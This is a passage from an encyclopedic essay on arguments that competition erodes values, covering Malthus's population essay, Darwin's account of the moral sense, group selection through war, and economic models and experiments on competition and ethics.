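# Arguments that competition erodes values, from Malthus to Moloch

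## The argument and its parts

Value erosion occurs when a value disappears from a population, or when people who still hold it stop acting on it, because acting on it is a competitive disadvantage. The value may be honesty, leisure, kindness to strangers or a day of rest. The competitors may be families, firms, nations or, in recent speculation, minds that run on computers. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave an early version of the idea in his 1798 essay on population. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave one of the best-known recent versions in a 2014 essay that personified the process as the god Moloch. In the two centuries between them, biologists, economists, sociologists and philosophers argued for and against the idea, rarely using the same terms.

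Most versions share a skeleton:

1. People or groups differ in a value. Some hold it, and others lack it or hold it more weakly.
2. The difference persists or passes on. Children take after their parents, recruits take after the organization that hires them, or a firm simply keeps its policy from year to year.
3. Acting on the value costs fitness, where fitness means whatever makes a type's share grow, such as children, capital, territory or copies.
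4. Nobody is able to stop the competition or to change what it rewards.
5. Therefore the value declines.

Variation, persistence and a difference in fitness come from evolutionary biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave them in 1970 as the logical skeleton of Darwin's argument. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the same core in most later summaries. The biologists' lists contain nothing like the premise that nobody can stop the competition. They don't need it, because animals such as finches can't foresee a result and agree on rules to prevent it. People can, so anyone who applies the argument to human values has to explain why they won't.

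### Which premise the critics deny

Few critics deny the premise that people differ, but a reformer could try to make it false by preventing anyone without the value from ever appearing. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, a philosophical paper on where selection might lead, considered this for a future in which minds copy themselves. He rejected it because some people alive now would give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and people like them would multiply.

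Persistence is easier to attack, because parents pass on their opinions much less reliably than their genes. If the children of hard-driving parents pick up a gentler value from teachers and neighbours, the parents' larger families only add to the number of people who hold the gentler value. Anyone who explains values by schooling, argument or fashion is committed to some form of this objection.

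Other critics deny that holding the value is a competitive disadvantage. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* starts from the puzzle that cooperators bear burdens that free riders escape. It considers the proposal that competition between groups selected for courage and faithfulness because these traits help a group win conflicts. If so, a trait that is a handicap in competition within a group can be an advantage when groups compete with each other.

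One can also accept that acting on a value puts its holders at a disadvantage, but deny that they must act on it yet. Carlsmith (2025) discusses this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that two rivals who want different things can fight, save and expand in the same way, and differ only in what they finally do with their winnings. Carlsmith doubts that this works for every value. Some values restrict how their holders can compete. A person who will not lie, for example, cannot copy a liar's strategy. Other values oblige their holders to spend resources on protecting the weak. His hardest case is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. A locust will burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, which a rival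 with any other use for those resources will not do.

People who trust in law, treaties or custom dispute the premise that nobody can stop the competition. Whether they are right depends largely on who is trying to stop it. One firm cannot end a price war, a trade association perhaps can, and a government usually can at home but not abroad.

The argument's conclusion does not quite follow from its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations that meet Lewontin's conditions and yet stop changing. If each of two types spreads when it is the rarer one, the population settles at a stable mixture. A value could persist in the same way. An honest trader, for example, might earn a premium in a town full of cheats but not among other honest traders. To rule out such cases, defenders of the argument must assume that the value remains a disadvantage however rare it becomes,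 and they do not always say so.

### Replacement and compulsion

A value can decline in two ways. One is replacement, in which people who lack the value displace those who hold it. For example, a baker closes on Sundays out of religious conviction, and a nearby supermarket that stays open takes some of his trade. After a few bad years he sells the bakery to a chain that opens every day, although nobody has changed their mind about Sunday trading.

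Compulsion is erosion in which the same people remain, but competition makes them act against the value or give it up. A second baker, just as devout, starts opening on Sundays because she cannot pay the rent otherwise. She stays in business and, at least for a time, keeps her belief, but she no longer observes the day of rest.

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, made a similar distinction between theories of change in general. In variational change, which they credit to Darwin, individuals stay the same while the proportions of different types shift. In transformational change, each individual changes, as when the universe evolves because every star in it ages. Replacement is variational and compulsion is transformational, though the second match is loose because stars age without competitive pressure. Levins and Lewontin also held that all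 theories of human history are transformational. If they were right, writers who use replacement to explain what happens to a society's values are bringing in a kind of explanation that historians had not used.

The two processes often occur together. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) gives the example of child labour. If one firm hires children at lower wages and cuts its prices, its competitors must do the same (compulsion) or go under (replacement). To explain the compulsion, Shleifer assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct as what economists call a normal good, something people buy less of as they get poorer. The rival's cheaper methods lower the market price and so reduce the owner's income. He can then afford less ethical conduct than before, even though his convictions haven't changed.

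Shleifer's discussion of bribery also contains both processes. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff has lower costs than an honest importer, which puts pressure on the honest importer to bribe too. The other process changes who becomes an officer. Where senior officials auction off the posts that bring in bribes, honest candidates cannot afford to bid, and the service fills with people who mean to recover the price by taking bribes.

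To show replacement, a researcher has to count types over time and establish that the value is passed on reliably and that its holders increase in number more slowly than other people. She does not need to show how competition affects anyone's state of mind. To show compulsion, she has to compare how the same people, or people assigned at random, behave under more and less competition.

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of that second kind. Huber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment with a competitive condition and a control. They randomly assigned participants to the designs and collected 18,123 completed observations. Some designs measured cheating, others donations to charity or generosity to another participant. On average, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.09 of a standard deviation, which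 is small. Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. There was strong statistical evidence of harm in four designs and equally strong evidence of a benefit in one. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. This is modest support for compulsion, from a setting in which no participant stood to lose a livelihood. It has no bearing on replacement, because no participant could drive another out of the population.

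The theory of compulsion is also in dispute. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) built a model in which stronger competition has two effects on a seller with scruples. Customers leave more readily, so the seller loses more sales by acting on those scruples. Prices and margins also fall, so each lost sale matters less. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving ethical conduct unchanged, if prices are flexible, the seller cares about consequences in proportion to the quantity sold, and the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output. The result fails where a regulator fixes prices, for non-profit organizations, and for suppliers so ethical that intense competition would make them lose money.

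These exceptions matter a good deal here, because the arguments about value erosion are mostly about competitors near the edge of survival. (Dewatripont and Tirole also discuss a "replacement logic", the excuse that somebody else will make the immoral sale if this seller refuses. That is a reason for giving in, and so it belongs with compulsion.)

The remedies differ because they need the agreement of different people. Devout bakers who open on Sundays under pressure all want their day of rest back, and a pact or law that binds every shop will give it to them without anyone having to change their values. The chain that took over the first baker's shop does not want such a law, so its opponents would have to impose one. If the pressure lifts while people still hold the value, their conduct can recover, but lifting it does not bring back people who held the value but have gone.

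Carlsmith makes a related distinction between races that every side would like to stop and values that have a built-in disadvantage. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so coordination helps if they can manage it. A locust likes the race, so it has no reason to agree to stop. This distinction differs slightly from the one between compulsion and replacement, since a rival who enjoys the race can also compel those who hate it. But the practical lesson is similar, because defenders of a value have to prevent or constrain competition with rivals who do not share it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, which frightens him because the power to do it could also serve a tyranny or stop a society from changing.

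Shleifer expects little from persuasion, the mildest remedy, except where competition is weak. Nike can afford to respond to protest because its brand earns it extra profits, but a subcontractor who is barely surviving cannot, however convinced he is. Shleifer also expects little from regulation where the state has little power to enforce it.

### A worked example

Replacement is easy to put into figures. Take two types that differ only in a value, and let the value cost its holders a tenth of a percentage point of growth. Those who hold it grow at a continuous rate of 1.9% a year and those who lack it at 2.0%. The faster type starts at 1% of the total. Write F for the size of the faster type and S for the size of the slower one. After t years

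F/S = (1/99) × e^(0.001t)

because the growth common to both cancels and only the gap of 0.001 is left. The faster type makes up 99% of the total when F/S reaches 99. At that point e^(0.001t) equals 99 × 99, or 9,801, and t is ln 9,801 divided by 0.001, about 9,190 years.

The pace of change is very uneven. After a century the faster type has gone from 1% to 1.1%, which few surveys could detect. It takes about 2,400 years to reach 10%, another 4,400 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 2,400 to go from 90% to 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same pattern in genetic models, where selection changes a population fastest when a type's share is near the middle and slowly when it is very low or very high. A replacement in its early stages is therefore hard to distinguish from no replacement. A larger gap would speed up the change. With a gap of one full percentage point, the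 whole process would take about 919 years.

The slower type grows throughout, doubling every 36 or 37 years. Whether its holders have lost anything depends on whether one minds only extinction or also a falling share, two outcomes that Bostrom distinguishes. No real population could keep this up, since 9,190 years of growth at 1.9% would multiply the slower type by something like 10^76. If a limit on food or space held the total constant and the gap in growth rates stayed the same, the shares would follow the same path, but the slower type would shrink to about a ninety-ninth of its starting number.

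The result depends on the gap lasting for nine thousand years. If it closed after the first thousand, the faster type would stay at 2.7%.

Conversion overturns the result as easily. Suppose that each year one in 2,000 of the faster type adopts the value and then grows at the slower rate. The two tendencies balance when each type has half of the total, and the value never falls below that. At one convert in 1,000, the faster type's share shrinks from the start. Conversions in the other direction speed up the value's decline, and would cause it even if both types grew equally fast. Biologists therefore treat selection and biased transmission as separate terms in a formula called the Price equation. Bostrom noted that in his own scenarios, if some holders of a value, or their offspring, drift away from it, at least as many must drift back.

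### Disagreement about direction

Writers disagree even on whether competition is bad for values. Some say it destroys them, while others say it created them, as in the proposal that conflict between groups bred courage. Dewatripont and Tirole trace the debate about markets to the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu and Hume credited markets with creating trust among strangers. They contrast this view with a tradition, going back to Karl Marx, which holds that markets promote unethical conduct. Still others fear the absence of competition. They argue that diligence and thrift decay where welfare, monopoly or long peace removes the penalty for idleness or improvidence.

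These positions contradict one another less than they appear to. All of them can accept that a value that reduces fitness will tend to decline and one that increases it will tend to spread. They disagree about which values have which effect, in what contest and over what period. Shleifer argued in a single article that competition spreads child labour and bribery in the short run, but that in the long run it makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. He supported the long-run claim with another economist's work on growth and moral change and offered no data of his own.

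### Influence and resemblance

When two writers on this subject make similar arguments, one may have learned from the other, or each may have reached the idea independently. Citations, acknowledgements and letters can show which happened. Bostrom cited three papers by the economist Robin Hanson and thanked him for comments, so Hanson's influence on him is documented. Bostrom also cited Malthus, which shows that he knew the work but not that he took his argument from it.

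Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one author borrowed an argument from another. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace are credited with discovering natural selection independently, although their theories were very much alike. Resemblance is even easier to mistake for borrowing in arguments about value erosion, because they have so few parts. Anyone who combines variation, persistence and a disadvantage to holding a value will reach roughly the same conclusion. A shared phrase or unusual example is better evidence of borrowing than shared reasoning.

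## Malthus: population pressure defeats benevolence

Malthus began writing about population because of an argument with his father in 1797 over an essay by William Godwin, a political philosopher and novelist then at the height of his fame. The historian Donald Winch tells the story in his introduction to Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. Malthus's father was a follower of Rousseau, and Winch infers that Godwin's vision of an equal society without government appealed to him. Malthus thought such a society impossible, and he published his reasons anonymously in 1798, when he was 32 and the curate of a small parish in Surrey.

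Godwin blamed human institutions for almost all vice. In a passage that Malthus quoted, he traced oppression, servility and fraud to the established system of property. He thought that if people lived in plenty and shared it equally, nobody would need to guard their food or worry about the next meal, and selfishness would vanish. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher, placed similar hopes in science. He proposed public funds to support the old, widows and orphans, and he saw no fixed limit to human improvement.

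Godwin and Condorcet had both considered the objection that a happy society would outgrow its food, but they put the danger far in the future. Godwin pointed out that three quarters of the habitable globe lay uncultivated and thought population could go on growing for "myriads of centuries". Condorcet hinted that people would by then have ways to avoid having children, a solution that Malthus dismissed as immoral.

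Malthus replied that the danger had always been present. He credited Hume, Adam Smith and Robert Wallace with much of the principle that food limits population, but he thought earlier writers had neglected to ask what holds population down to the level of the food supply. His answer was misery and vice, and he concluded that no reform of property or government could get rid of them.

### The two ratios

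Malthus assumed that people need food and that sexual desire will stay about as strong as it is. Godwin had speculated that desire might fade, but Malthus saw no sign of this in the past four thousand years. He then argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling at regular intervals, while the food supply grows at best arithmetically, by a fixed amount in each interval.

Malthus took his doubling time of 25 years from North America, where land was plentiful and people married young. The four provinces of New England had 21,200 settlers in 1643 and half a million people in 1760, although he believed more people had left than arrived between those years. Those figures imply a doubling about every 25 or 26 years.

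Malthus had no comparable evidence for food. He supposed that Britain might double its harvest in the first 25 years, which he considered generous, and then increase it by the same amount every 25 years after that. He put Britain's population at seven million.

| Years from start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food can support (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
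| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

Malthus knew that the 77 million hungry people in the last row could never exist. The figure measures the population pressure that something has to hold back. His conclusion does not depend on these exact ratios. As Winch notes, Malthus needed only the weaker assumption that population can grow faster than food production.

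Food in the American colonies had kept pace with a doubling population, an apparent counterexample to Malthus's argument. He compared the colonies' empty land to a large reservoir fed by a moderate stream. As the number of settlers grows, they can draw more water each year, until the reservoir runs dry and only the stream is left.

### The checks

Malthus described two kinds of check on population. One, the preventive check, works through foresight. A gentleman on a modest income fears that marriage would reduce him to the company of farmers and tradesmen, and a labourer on eighteen pence a day hesitates to divide it among four or five people. So they marry late or never, and Malthus thought this restraint almost always led to sexual vice.

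The positive check acts on people already born, and mainly on the poor. More of their children die, and those who survive grow up stunted. Malthus remarked that country boys who looked fourteen or fifteen were often eighteen or nineteen. To the preventive and positive checks he added war, epidemics, crowded cities, unhealthy trades and "vicious customs with respect to women", and he classed all of them as misery or vice.

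In an ordinary country the checks produce a slow cycle. Population grows a little faster than the food supply, so wages fall and bread costs more. Labourers work harder for the same living and put off marriage, and population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land, food catches up, life becomes tolerable, and people start marrying again. Malthus admitted that this cycle was hard to observe. He blamed historians, who had written almost entirely about the upper classes.

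### Godwin's society over fifty years

In his tenth chapter, Malthus tests Godwin's theory by imagining it fully realized in Britain, with every cause of misery and vice removed. War has ended, and most people live in clean houses in hamlets and on farms. They share the farm work and divide the produce according to need. Couples stay together for as long as both wish. It hardly matters how many children a woman has or who the father is, because people with plenty of food give it to those who lack it.

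Malthus could not conceive of a society more favourable to births than this one, in which no couple has to fear that its children will go hungry. He guessed that fewer than one woman in a hundred would reach 23 without a family. He thought the population might then double in under 15 years, but he assumed 25 years to be cautious.

Food production would have to double in the same 25 years. Malthus thought this would probably take half of every man's time, rather than the half hour a day Godwin had expected. The islanders would have to plough up their pastures and nearly give up meat. Ploughing up the pastures might defeat its own purpose, because English soil needs manure from cattle. Malthus assumes food production doubles anyway, so in his scenario fourteen million people have enough to eat after 25 years.

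In the next 25 years the population reaches 28 million, but there is only enough food for 21 million. People begin to pick the corn before it is ripe, or to hide more than their share. Nobody sends provisions to the mother with a large family, and her children sicken. A few people remain benevolent for a while, but soon everyone acts out of self-love. All this has taken 50 years. Malthus thought the system would be in ruins in less than 30 years if the population doubled every 15.

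The thefts threaten the harvest, so the islanders call a convention. It divides the land and protects each man's stock with severe penalties, including death. Its members then reason that no possible harvest will be enough as long as everyone provides for every child, and that the most natural remedy is to make each man support his own children. This brings back marriage, or something like it. Malthus derives the sexual double standard from the same reasoning. The public has to support a deserted woman's children, and her offence is easier to detect than the man's, so society disgraces her more. He calls this a breach of natural justice but considers its origin natural.

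Inequality follows within a generation. Children from large families are born into a country where other people already own all the land. They have to offer their labour to whoever has spare food, and when many of them compete for that food, their wages fall to bare subsistence. Britain again has owners and labourers, and self-love is again the main motive. Godwin had treated property as the cause of selfishness, but in Malthus's story want causes it, and people set up property to limit the damage.

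### Why benevolence gives way

Malthus describes value erosion by compulsion, in which hunger forces people to abandon their benevolence. He made every islander benevolent at the start, and he attributed the collapse to laws of nature and not to "any original depravity of man". No selfish type arrives from outside or has more children than its neighbours. In his account, the few who stay benevolent longest do not die out because of it, and his argument does not depend on their doing so. Most of the islanders are descendants of the founders by the fiftieth year, so the population is not literally the same individuals throughout. But the whole population gives up benevolence together when food runs short, much as Shleifer's factory owner gives up his scruples when his income falls.

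If scarcity suppresses benevolence, plenty should revive it. Malthus's remarks on America fit this reading. He associated the rapid growth of the settlements there with purer manners, and wrote that there was no truer measure of a people's "happiness and innocence" than how fast its population grew. In his theory the relief cannot last, because plenty leads to more births and the larger population uses up the surplus.

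Malthus's inference from scarcity to vice is less secure than his arithmetic. In his first chapter he called misery an absolutely necessary result of population pressure but vice only a highly probable one, because people can resist temptation. In the tenth chapter he wrote that the temptations were too strong for human nature. His only support for this stronger claim was a vivid scene. Hungry people might steal, but they might also ration and share their food, and he did not explain why twenty-eight million people who had shared all their lives would steal instead.

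Malthus's convention raises another difficulty. If Godwin's citizens are reasonable enough to assemble, diagnose the problem and agree on laws that carry the death penalty, they could presumably have agreed on smaller families twenty years earlier and kept their common store. Malthus's best answer is that under common provision no couple has to support its own children, so each has a reason to exceed any limit. That explains why a limit would need enforcing, but it does not show that making each father support his own children is the only way to enforce one, and Malthus discusses no other.

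Malthus does describe one group replacing another elsewhere in the 1798 book, in a chapter on the peoples who overran the Roman Empire. Hungry tribes of herdsmen moved in search of pasture, and the peaceful inhabitants in their path could not withstand them. When two such tribes met, they fought what Malthus called "a struggle for existence", and many tribes must have perished. He described the survivors, from China to the Baltic, as brave, hardy and fond of war. This passage could have supported a theory of how values are selected, but Malthus used it to explain the migrations and left it out of his case against Godwin.

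Malthus also feared that too little pressure could erode values. England's poor laws entitled paupers to support from their parish. He argued that this support let men marry without the means to keep a family, which added mouths without adding food. He thought it also weakened thrift, sobriety and what he called the spirit of independence. He wanted to abolish the parish system and keep workhouses with hard fare for extreme cases. He held that severe want destroys kindness and that security against want destroys self-reliance. These claims are consistent because they concern different values, but they leave a rather narrow range of hardship in which a population could keep both kindness and self-reliance.

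### Moral restraint

Godwin soon objected that labourers in civilized countries seemed to live well above the bare minimum. In 1803 Malthus published a second edition so much enlarged that he said it might be considered a new work. In its preface he announced a check on population that was neither vice nor misery, and said he had tried to "soften some of the harshest conclusions" of the first edition.

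Malthus named the new check moral restraint and defined it as putting off marriage for prudent reasons and behaving with complete sexual morality in the meantime. A man who delays marriage and visits prostitutes shows prudence, but Malthus still classed his conduct as vice.

Adding moral restraint changes the argument. In the 1798 version every possible check on population was a form of misery or vice, so a society could exchange one for the other but could not escape both. A population that practises moral restraint widely enough can keep its numbers within its food supply without either. Poverty then depends partly on how people behave, and teaching them to behave differently becomes worthwhile. Malthus did not expect too much from this. When critics said his survey of past societies gave moral restraint too little weight, he answered that in his strict sense of the term he feared he had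 been about right, and would be glad to learn otherwise. He also continued to favour gradually abolishing poor relief.

Nor did he think that moral restraint rescued Godwin. Friends advised him to drop the chapters on equal societies because the public had lost interest in them. In the last edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, which appeared in 1826, he explained that he had kept them because an answer to such systems, based on population, should be on record somewhere. His position makes sense given how he defined the new check. People restrain themselves out of prudence when they will have to feed their own children, and in Godwin's society they will not. A benevolent islander might still delay having children for the sake of the common store, but that would be a different motive, and those who delayed would be making room for the children of those who did not. (Francis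 Galton later turned a similar point against moral restraint itself, arguing that the prudent would leave fewer descendants.)

### Godwin's reply

Godwin answered Malthus in 1820 with a book, *Of Population*, which drew some of its evidence from places where population had fallen. One was Hispaniola, which by Godwin's figures had three million inhabitants in 1492. The historian William Robertson had traced their decline to 60,000, then to 14,000, and finally to extinction. Godwin thought this should make any friend of humanity wonder whether the real danger was depopulation.

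Hispaniola is poor evidence against Malthus, who had always counted conquest and cruelty among the checks on population. It shows how quickly people can destroy a population, not how fast one grows in peace and plenty. Ancient Sparta is more relevant. Godwin quoted Aristotle's remark that Spartan territory could maintain 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry, yet the number of citizens had fallen to one thousand. Malthus had claimed that population invariably increases where there is food for it, so a decline in population on ample land would contradict him. But Aristotle was counting citizens, and a Spartan who became too poor to pay his share of the common meals lost his citizenship. Some of the missing thousands may have lost their status and continued to have children.

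Malthus declined to write a full answer. In the 1826 edition he gave only a short statement of his reasons for not replying.

### Tests of the mechanism

Economists have since turned Malthus's account into a model with testable predictions. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out a simple version. Income per worker is

y = (AX/L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. More workers on the same land means less income for each. Adults spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is γy/ρ. Population is steady when that number is one, which happens at an income of

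y = ρ/γ

The formula no longer contains technology or land. Suppose that α is one half and technology suddenly doubles. Income per person jumps by 41%, people raise more children, and more workers share the gain. A generation later income per person is 19% above its old level, and a generation after that 9%. Eventually the population doubles and income per person returns to its old level.

Long-run income in this model need not be at starvation level, because it depends on γ. If adults cut the share of their income they spend on children by a tenth, long-run income is about 11% higher and the population is smaller. This is roughly what Malthus hoped moral restraint would do.

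The model predicts that before industrialization, countries with better technology or land had denser populations but not higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population estimates from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and income estimates from the economic historian Angus Maddison. They used the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a stand-in for technology, reasoning that early farmers gained a lasting head start. They measured land by how much of it is arable and how well its soil and climate suit crops, and they adjusted for latitude, access to water and continent.

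Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer farming history was associated with 1.09% higher population density, and 1% more productive land with 0.58% higher density. To check whether early farming was the cause, a second estimate used only the variation in farming history that could be traced to the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory. The effect of farming history then rose to 2.08%, in a smaller sample of 96 countries.

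Income figures exist for far fewer countries. The table gives Ashraf and Galor's estimates for the countries that have both density and income figures. Each entry is the percentage difference in density or income associated with 1% more years of farming or with land that is 1% more productive.

| Year | Countries | Farming history: density | Farming history: income | Land: density | Land: income |
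|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All six effects on density are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects on income is. With around thirty countries, though, the estimates for farming history are rough. Within two standard errors, its effect in 1500 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5 on density and from −0.1 to 0.4 on income. The estimates for land are much more precise, at roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for density and −0.01 to 0.09 for income, so they are the better evidence for Malthus.

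Ashraf and Galor also found that countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 had larger gains in population density over the following thousand years, while their incomes changed little. This makes it less likely that some fixed feature of the countries produced the whole pattern.

The income data are the weak point. The test would be circular if Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that everyone before 1500 lived near subsistence, but he indicated that he had not. Ashraf and Galor also repeated the analysis with less weight on groups of countries that share an identical income figure, and the effects on income stayed small. This reduces the influence of copied figures, but the income figures for the year 1 are still guesses.

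Ashraf and Galor also cite country studies on the other half of Malthus's mechanism, how births and deaths respond to income. In England between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and in Sweden in the eighteenth and nineteenth, higher incomes went with more births and fewer deaths. Together with the density results, this supports Malthus against Godwin and Condorcet on timing, because population was already absorbing the gains from better farming many centuries before the earth was full. But he was wrong to predict that it always would. Average income has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, and births fell as countries grew rich.

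None of this tests whether want destroys benevolence. Ashraf and Galor measured population density and income, and their model contains no theft, charity or hoarding. A village at the replacement income would look the same in their data whether it shared its grain or fought over it. The density figures also don't show whether late marriage, disease or war was keeping numbers down, although Malthus thought a society's moral condition depended on this. To test his claim about benevolence, a historian would need records of conduct, such as thefts, alms or abandoned infants, before and after a sharp change in living standards. The Black Death of 1348 to 1350 is one candidate, because in the model a sudden loss of population raises survivors' incomes for a generation or more. If Malthus was right about want, people should have become more generous as wages rose after the plague, and less generous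 as the population recovered over later generations.

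## Darwin: the moral sense as a product of selection

Charles Darwin read Malthus's essay on population in the autumn of 1838, fifteen months after he began a systematic enquiry into how species change. He wrote in his autobiography, in a passage reproduced in Memorial University's *Malthus On Population*, that he picked it up for amusement. It struck him that in a struggle for existence "favourable variations would tend to be preserved" and unfavourable ones destroyed. Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* dates the reading to 28 September. Darwin, writing four decades later, remembered it as October, and he may also have misremembered how suddenly the idea came to him.

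Darwin took from Malthus the idea that population presses on the food supply. Malthus had argued that this pressure brings misery and vice to a population as a whole, while Darwin asked which individuals survive it. The American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* gives the examples of a plant that tolerates drought and an animal with an unusually thick coat. Each tends to live longer and leave more offspring than its fellows, and if the offspring inherit the advantage, it becomes more common. Scarcity forces Malthus's islanders to give up their benevolence, whereas Darwin's process changes a population by replacing some individuals with the offspring of others, and it can add a trait as well as remove one.

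Darwin gave population pressure a useful role that it had lacked in Malthus's attack on Godwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he regretted how fast people multiply, because it led to infanticide, poverty and late marriage. But he thought that our ancestors would never have become human without a severe struggle for existence.

### How a conscience forms

Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He explained the origin of conscience through social instincts, memory, language and habit.

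Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. Darwin collected many cases, including one in Abyssinia where dogs cut a young baboon off from its troop, and a large male came back down the mountain and led it away. (Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist and naturalist, later built his theory of mutual aid on similar observations.) Darwin admitted that herds also drive out or kill their wounded. He thought these social instincts had spread because animals that stayed together escaped more dangers and communities with the most sympathetic members reared the most offspring.

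Darwin argued that memory turns these instincts into a conscience. Hunger and anger are strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly afterwards. Goodwill towards one's companions is weaker but nearly always present. A man who steals food because he is starving will later compare a faint memory of hunger with a sympathy he still feels, and regret the theft. Darwin compared him to a swallow that abandons her nestlings when the urge to migrate overcomes her. He wrote that she would feel agonies of remorse if, once in the south, she could picture them dying of cold.

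Once people can talk, they can tell each other how they expect everyone to behave. Sympathy makes them care about these expectations, so praise and blame become powerful guides to conduct, though not always good ones. Darwin remarked that a Hindu who had eaten unclean food might feel more remorse than one who had stolen. Finally, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community, until a man no longer has to struggle with himself before doing right. Darwin thought children could probably inherit habits of self-command, an idea that biologists later gave up.

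Darwin thought that other intelligent social animals could develop a different conscience from ours. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees kill drones and queens kill rival queens, and Darwin explained this hatred, like parental love, by its benefit to the community. He thought a bee with a human intellect would still have a sense of right and wrong and suffer remorse, but over different acts.

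The bee example distinguishes having a conscience from what that conscience requires. Darwin's four parts explain why a thinking social animal would feel obligations of some kind, while its ancestors' living conditions determine much of what those obligations are. He also proposed to measure morality by the "general good", which he defined as rearing the greatest possible number of individuals in full health and vigour under the conditions they face. By that standard, the bees' killings are right for bees. This definition nearly equates moral goodness with a community's fitness, although Darwin said the definition might need some limitation.

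Darwin did not consistently explain morality by selection. He called kindness to animals one of the noblest human virtues, but he thought it arose incidentally as sympathy spread, and he did not claim that it helped anyone rear more children. He expected such virtues to spread through instruction, example and public opinion. He thought selection had produced the original sympathy but did little or nothing to extend it to other nations and species.

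### The man who leaves no children

Darwin saw that the usefulness of brave and loyal men to their tribe did not explain how such men became common within it. The bravest go to the front in war and die in larger numbers than others. A man who would rather die than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Natural selection within a tribe therefore seemed scarcely able to have increased the number of such men.

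Darwin thought that a habit of kindness could have started from a "low motive": as people learned to reason, they found that those who give help usually get it back. He thought praise and blame had a stronger effect. A man with no deep instinct for self-sacrifice might still risk his life for glory, and by inspiring others he might do more for his tribe than he could have done by having children. Competition between tribes could also spread morality. High morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage within their tribe, but Darwin argued that a tribe with many courageous, faithful and sympathetic members would defeat most others and spread, and that "this would be natural selection".

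A small calculation shows how war between tribes can spread bravery even while it declines within each tribe. Suppose one tribe has 80 brave members and 20 cautious ones, and another has 20 brave and 80 cautious. In both tribes, the brave leave 10% fewer children than the cautious. The braver tribe wins a war and grows to 120 people in the next generation, while the loser shrinks to 80. The share of brave people falls from 80% to about 78% in the first tribe and from 20% to about 18% in the second. Across both tribes, it rises from 50% to about 54% because the tribe with more brave people is now larger.

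The gain cannot continue for long with only two tribes. Once the braver tribe has taken all the land, it has no one left to defeat, while its cautious members keep increasing relative to its brave ones. Courage can last only if tribes keep fighting and keep differing in how many brave members they have.

The virtues that spread in this way are also limited to the tribe. Darwin concluded that murder and treachery inside the tribe brought infamy, while killing or robbing an outsider could bring honour. He relied on travellers' reports about peoples he called savages, and his descriptions of them are often contemptuous, but this conclusion follows directly from his theory, because loyalty to one's own side helps win wars and mercy to the other side does not.

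### Did war spread altruism?

Most biologists came to doubt that selection between groups could favour sacrifices for people outside the family. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, this was mainly because they thought groups were too alike genetically. If every tribe has about the same share of brave people, one tribe's victory over another hardly changes the overall share.

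Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, tried to put numbers on Darwin's answer. In his model, altruists pay a cost c in expected offspring, and their only effect on others is to make their group more likely to win a fight. When two groups fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes its territory and splits in two. Altruism spreads if c is below a critical value, which works out as

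c* = 4da × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here d is the share of deaths due to war, a measures how much altruists improve a group's chance of winning, F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the size of a group. The formula includes 1/n because an altruist shares in the victory he helps win. If F is zero and groups are very large, c* is zero, and no costly altruism can spread, however many deaths war causes.

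Bowles estimated d from 15 archaeological data sets, which record wounds on skeletons, and 8 ethnographic studies of hunter-gatherers. War accounted for an average of about 14% of deaths in both kinds of source. The archaeological figures ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at one site in Nubia. For F he used 0.075, the median of the genetic estimates he had collected. He had no way to measure a, and used a value of 2 in his main illustrations. With that value, a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about three fights in five.

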